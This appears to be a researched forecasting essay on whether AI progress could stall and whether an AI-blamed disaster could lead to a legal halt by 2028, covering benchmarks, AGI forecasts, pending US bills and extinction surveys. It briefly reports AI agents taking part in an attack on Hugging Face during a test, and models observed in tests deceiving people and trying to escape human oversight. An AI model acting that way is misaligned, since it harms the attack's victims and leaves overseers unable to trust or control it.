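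Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to truly advanced AI and wants to build "world models" that learn from physical data, according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. LeCun has since founded a company to do this, so he has a stake in being right. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, told The Guardian that AI could "hit a wall" but that this was unlikely. He feared a financial crash if it did, because investors are counting on steady advances.

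Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, people might not give them up. Customers pay for chatbots that are useful today, and most customers probably don't care whether the same method leads to human-level intelligence.

### Capabilities and adoption in 2026

According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, an expert panel convened by Stanford's AI100 project concluded in November 2026 that scaling was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The second claim has better evidence than the first.

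Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. The last increase was about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. By this measure, progress had neither slowed nor sharply accelerated by September 2026.

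Mathematics improved much faster. The best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, when Epoch launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the gap. Ord could fairly reply that mathematics is a subject in which developers can check answers.

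Recent time horizons don't settle the question, because METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was only a minimum and METR did not consider its June results robust either.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

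These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but they leave out a lot. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as Amazon, and the profit figure would stay the same if the same companies earned ten times as much from AI. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year, so some customers must be using AI far more heavily than before.

### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters mean different things by it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about two easier standards. Here are the main forecasts from 2026:

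| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, in July | One system passes several tests, including conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
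| Metaculus users, in July | One system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in spring | A leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to program | Mid-2028 |

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, their estimates imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the median date is later. On the same assumption, they gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive before 2040, or about 20 per cent overall.

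Experts' forecasts depend heavily on the question. A 2023 survey of thousands of AI scientists produced a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for the automation of every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully, and points out that being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, needed a correction after titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s model, showed that it had misreported the answers to one question.

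Cautious forecasts of how AI would do on tests have proved too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Another forecast may already be too cautious. The median expert on the 2026 panel expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. If Mythos Preview's time horizon at that success rate was about three hours in March 2026, and AI time horizons have since doubled every four to seven months, AI should reach eight hours between late summer 2026 and early 2027.

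Bold forecasts about AI replacing workers have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines could replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists, who do much else. AI seems to pass tests sooner than forecasters expect, but then to take longer than they expect to change workplaces.

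### Accidents if progress slows

Slow progress would make an AI takeover by the end of 2028 very unlikely, because takeover scenarios require AI far more capable than today's. It would do much less to prevent ordinary accidents, which become more frequent as use grows if the model doesn't improve. For example, an AI agent that makes a serious mistake once in every million tasks would make an average of one a day if its customers gave it a million tasks a day, and three a day if they tripled their use.

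The driverless car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023 ran on software that was far from AGI. Wooldridge's examples, such as a bad update to a fleet of cars, also require no better AI than companies already have. If progress slowed, attackers would still gain capabilities until open-weight models caught up with the frontier.

Slower progress would give people time to learn from accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX was worth repairing because airlines would fly it for decades, whereas a repair to an AI model may be obsolete within months. If models changed less, rules and safety habits would stay useful for longer. But someone would still have to apply them, and OpenAI had left its monitors switched off during the July tests.

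Governments would still have reason to regulate the AI already in use. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Senator describes how an accident might cause an AI winter. Companies racing to be first would deploy AI without understanding the risks, and a disaster would kill many people or lose a great deal of money. Governments would respond with overly broad rules, and funding for products and research would dry up. He considers this an extreme outcome and thinks a gradual loss of excitement is far more likely. No past AI winter began this way, since sponsors withdrew in the 1970s and 1980s because AI could do too little. However, companies in those decades did not use AI for tasks like driving taxis, where a failure can kill people.

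## From a disaster to a halt: the steps and the forecasts

No past AI winter began with an accident, so there is no historical record of how often an AI disaster leads to a halt. But the claim can be split into steps, and there is evidence about some of them.

### Four steps and two products

Four things would have to happen. First, a disaster occurs by the end of 2028. Second, people blame AI for it. Third, a government responds with a binding law or order to stop. Fourth, the stop spreads to every major developer, covers both the training and use of their models, and lasts for, say, at least a year.

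Here are two sets of values for these steps. They are illustrations, not measurements.

| Step | Lower values | Higher values |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster occurs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| People blame AI, if there is a disaster | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A government orders a binding stop, if people blame AI | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The stop covers all major developers and lasts, if there is one | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four | 0.009, or about 1% | 0.096, or about 10% |

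Each value after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The 0.1 in the fourth row is the chance that a stop spreads and holds once some government has ordered it, after a disaster that people blame on AI. The overall chance of a worldwide halt is far smaller. Anyone who estimates the later values without assuming the earlier steps will count the same doubts several times and get a product that is much too low. This mistake is easy to make because avoiding it requires imagining how politicians would behave just after a catastrophe.

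The averages also hide differences between ordinary and enormous disasters. Suppose that nine disasters in ten are ordinary, like a very bad computer outage, and the tenth is enormous. People blame AI for 60 per cent of each kind. After an ordinary disaster blamed on AI, a government orders a stop 25 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of those stops spread and last. After an enormous one, the figures are 75 and 30 per cent. These assumptions give almost the same averages as the lower column and the same total of about 0.9 per cent, but the enormous disasters cause about three-quarters of the halts. The insiders' forecast of a major event within six to twelve months is therefore weak evidence for a halt unless the event is also enormous.

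The second step could fail for the same reasons that the November outages were so hard to explain. The last two steps depend mostly on politics.

### Whether disasters change laws

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He found that an earthquake creates much more pressure for preventive laws than an equally damaging hurricane, according to University at Albany's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*. He says this is because scientists do far more work on earthquakes before they happen, so they have proposals to offer afterwards.

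AI is closer to earthquakes in this respect. Hundreds of specialists already study how it might fail, and several have drafted laws. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland considered conditions under which disasters lead to new policy, including media attention, wide public concern, active advocacy groups and existing policy ideas. AI had all of these by late 2026. A disaster that people blame on AI seems likely to lead to some sort of new law.

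It is much less likely that the law would be a ban. Witnesses who testified to Congress about a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about relief, according to Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. After a long blackout, Congress would first have to restore power and compensate people. In related work on climate, Galanis and colleagues (2026) argue that a disaster can change what the public believes without changing what governments do, and that the cost of recovery can even slow prevention.

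The United States has responded to some disasters quickly and severely, but those responses were narrower or shorter than an industry-wide halt. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The act required tankers to have double hulls, but the requirement was phased in until 2015, and tankers kept sailing throughout. If the disaster that insiders expect came between April and October 2027, a law on the same timetable would pass between September 2028 and March 2029.

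Officials who already have the authority can act much faster. The US government closed the country's airspace within hours of the first attack on 11 September 2001, but airlines began flying again two days later. In 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted three years but applied only to federally funded research.

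AI incidents have so far led to even narrower rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) mentions a backlash against a biased visa algorithm in Britain, a law on the use of AI to assess job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Nobody died in these cases, so they are a poor guide to what would follow a mass-casualty event. The nuclear accidents are a better guide, and they led to lasting national exits from nuclear power but not a worldwide exit.

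### What voters want

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast".

Support for a stop depends heavily on how the poll question is asked. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described a bill to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent of likely voters supported it, including 63 per cent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University offered several choices. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that 30 per cent wanted a pause until experts could assess the safety of powerful systems, 47 per cent wanted slower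 development, 14 per cent the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one. Many people who might have said yes to a pause seem to choose a milder option when one is offered. In the same poll, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China.

The polls are also mostly about development. An AI disaster could change people's minds, but for now they want to slow AI down, not give it up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reached the same conclusion from its own September poll.

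Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also approved limits on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Democrats who opposed data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

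Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on building data centres could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Such bans would hurt developers badly, but data centres already running would stay open, and the companies could build in other states or countries.

### The bills in Congress

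Three bills introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026 would give the government new powers to stop AI. None had passed by early December.

| Bill | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial systems, after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | A model that poses a catastrophic risk | A sponsor is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development until new rules exist, and superintelligence permanently | In House and Senate committees |

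The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. This is the bill most directly concerned with deployment, since it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

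Lieu's bill has some large gaps. He introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. It exempts incidents during structured testing, and the agents were taking part in a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released.

The bill also covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this excludes models in their first year on sale and probably most open-weight models, which are free to download. A company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day, about a ninth of the roughly $184 million a day that Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

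The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the toughest of the three bills. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and, until the department had staff and safety rules, bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems or releasing new ones. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. Some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison.

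Even this bill is meant to leave current products on sale. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But he also said the bill would ban models that deceive people or try to escape human oversight. Researchers have observed current models doing both in tests, so a strict regulator could use that wording against a model already in service.

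The group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That movement drew enormous crowds and helped make arms control popular, but the superpowers never agreed to the freeze it asked for.

### The president and existing powers

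Donald Trump will be president until 20 January 2029, so he can veto any bill that Congress passes before the end of 2028. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 senators and about 31 representatives to override a veto.

Trump might sign a law much milder than a halt, such as one requiring audits. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicts that a bill regulating frontier models will pass in early 2027, possibly with the president's signature. A disaster would make it harder for Trump to refuse, and some Republicans already support a slowdown.

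The administration doesn't need a new law to act. The precedent is Lutnick's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, which followed a report of a jailbreak rather than a disaster. A narrow stop after a real disaster could therefore be more likely than either column of the table suggests.

Other authorities have some power. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only within the EU. California makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not give officials a general power to switch models off. State attorneys general can ask a court to stop a harmful practice. None of these authorities could halt AI across the United States or in China.

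### Rivalry with China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

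A warning channel would help after an accident, because each government could tell the other that the accident was not an attack, but it would not oblige either government to stop anything. On the same trip, Trump rejected any global regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

Bessent's lesson from AI attacks is the opposite of the one Hinton hopes for. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American developers had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If an attacker used a Chinese model to cause a blackout in Ohio, many American officials would probably agree with him.

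*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of the race. As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth 0, and whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that takes 500 points from each side. The winner expects 100 − 50 = 50 points and the loser expects −50, so winning is better by 100 points.

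Now a smaller accident leads both sides to believe that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 points. The winner expects 0 and the loser −100. Both expect worse outcomes than before, but winning is still better by 100 points, so they have as much reason to race. If each side also thinks its rival is more careless, and that a win by the rival would carry a 20 per cent chance of disaster, then making disaster look worse increases the advantage of winning from 150 to 200 points, and the accident speeds up the race.

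The example leaves out the possibility that both sides stop. If each could check that the other had stopped, the risk would fall for both, and a bigger disaster would give them a stronger reason to agree. Even in the paper's account, a severe enough accident could change the incentives by leading governments to impose liability on developers. An agreement to stop would depend heavily on inspection, and in late 2026 the two governments had only begun to discuss how to share testing methods.

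### What a ban could not reach

Open-weight models are another obstacle to a halt. Britain's cyber agency thinks these models trail the frontier by four to six months in hacking ability. A year-long halt would have to stop developers everywhere from publishing new ones, and the copies already on people's computers would still work. According to NDTV, experts quoted in Axios' report on the companies' disaster planning doubted that anyone could shut down every AI system.

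A halt could still succeed without reaching every copy. Most people use AI through a large company's website or app, and few would set up their own model if ChatGPT and its rivals disappeared. Businesses and criminals would have a stronger reason to do so.

The economy's dependence on AI would make a long halt painful. Even the prospect of restrictions on data centres hurt investors. On the day after the midterms, Japan's main share index fell more than 4 per cent and CoreWeave about 9 per cent. A ban on using AI would cause much larger losses and draw complaints from companies that had built their work around AI models. AI companies would be ready to argue against a ban. Digital Trends reports that their disaster planning includes preparing to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules.

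All this makes the lower column's value for the fourth step more believable, and even 0.1 may be too high before 2029. The third value may be too low, for the reason Lutnick's letter suggests. If the third value were 0.8 and the fourth 0.02, with the first two unchanged, the product would be about 0.5 per cent.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

People who warn about AI often give a probability that it will kill everyone, sometimes called p(doom). The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which experts and superforecasters discussed their estimates for months. Here are the median answers:

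| Forecasters | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, from a survey of 2,778 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, from the same survey | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
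| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |

The researchers' median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice as high as their median for extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one case of the second and cannot be more likely. Different groups answered the two questions, and the more specific wording probably brought a vivid story to mind. The same person could easily give either answer depending on the wording.

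Individuals disagree even more. In 2025, Amodei gave a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. In 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thinks the risk from present models is low. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent and LeCun's is below 0.01 per cent.

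More discussion doesn't seem to settle the matter. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks examining one another's arguments. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. Both were close to where they had started.

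### Disasters short of extinction

Forecasts of smaller disasters are rarer but more relevant to a halt by 2028, because people would survive to order the halt. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast was a 0.35 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters' was 0.01 per cent. Those forecasts are old, and a far smaller disaster could still change the law.

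A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for genetic material. At 1.5 per cent a year, the risk over two years would be about 3 per cent. Only the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year would be due to AI, and investigators might never prove its role in a particular outbreak.

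Bridgewater's estimate is much higher, at one in three within a year, but it is for a less extreme event, an economically destabilising attack, so the forecasts are compatible. The first value in the chain can be anything from almost zero to 0.8, depending on what counts as a disaster.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check extinction forecasts the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the hundreds of days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Metaculus has asked its users whether humans will go extinct by 2100, but users who say no can never lose points, because nobody would be alive to score them if they were wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few years, and they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

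The samples have problems too. About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Employees of AI companies know more than most people about the newest models, but many chose that work because they already thought AI was extremely important.

The numbers are still good evidence that fear of a catastrophe is common among people who know the field, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Taken literally, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the term "red line event" for one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and examines what happens if the regulator has greatly overestimated that cost. A government that trusted these estimates might stop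 AI before any disaster, in which case AI would not have ended its own deployment by failing.
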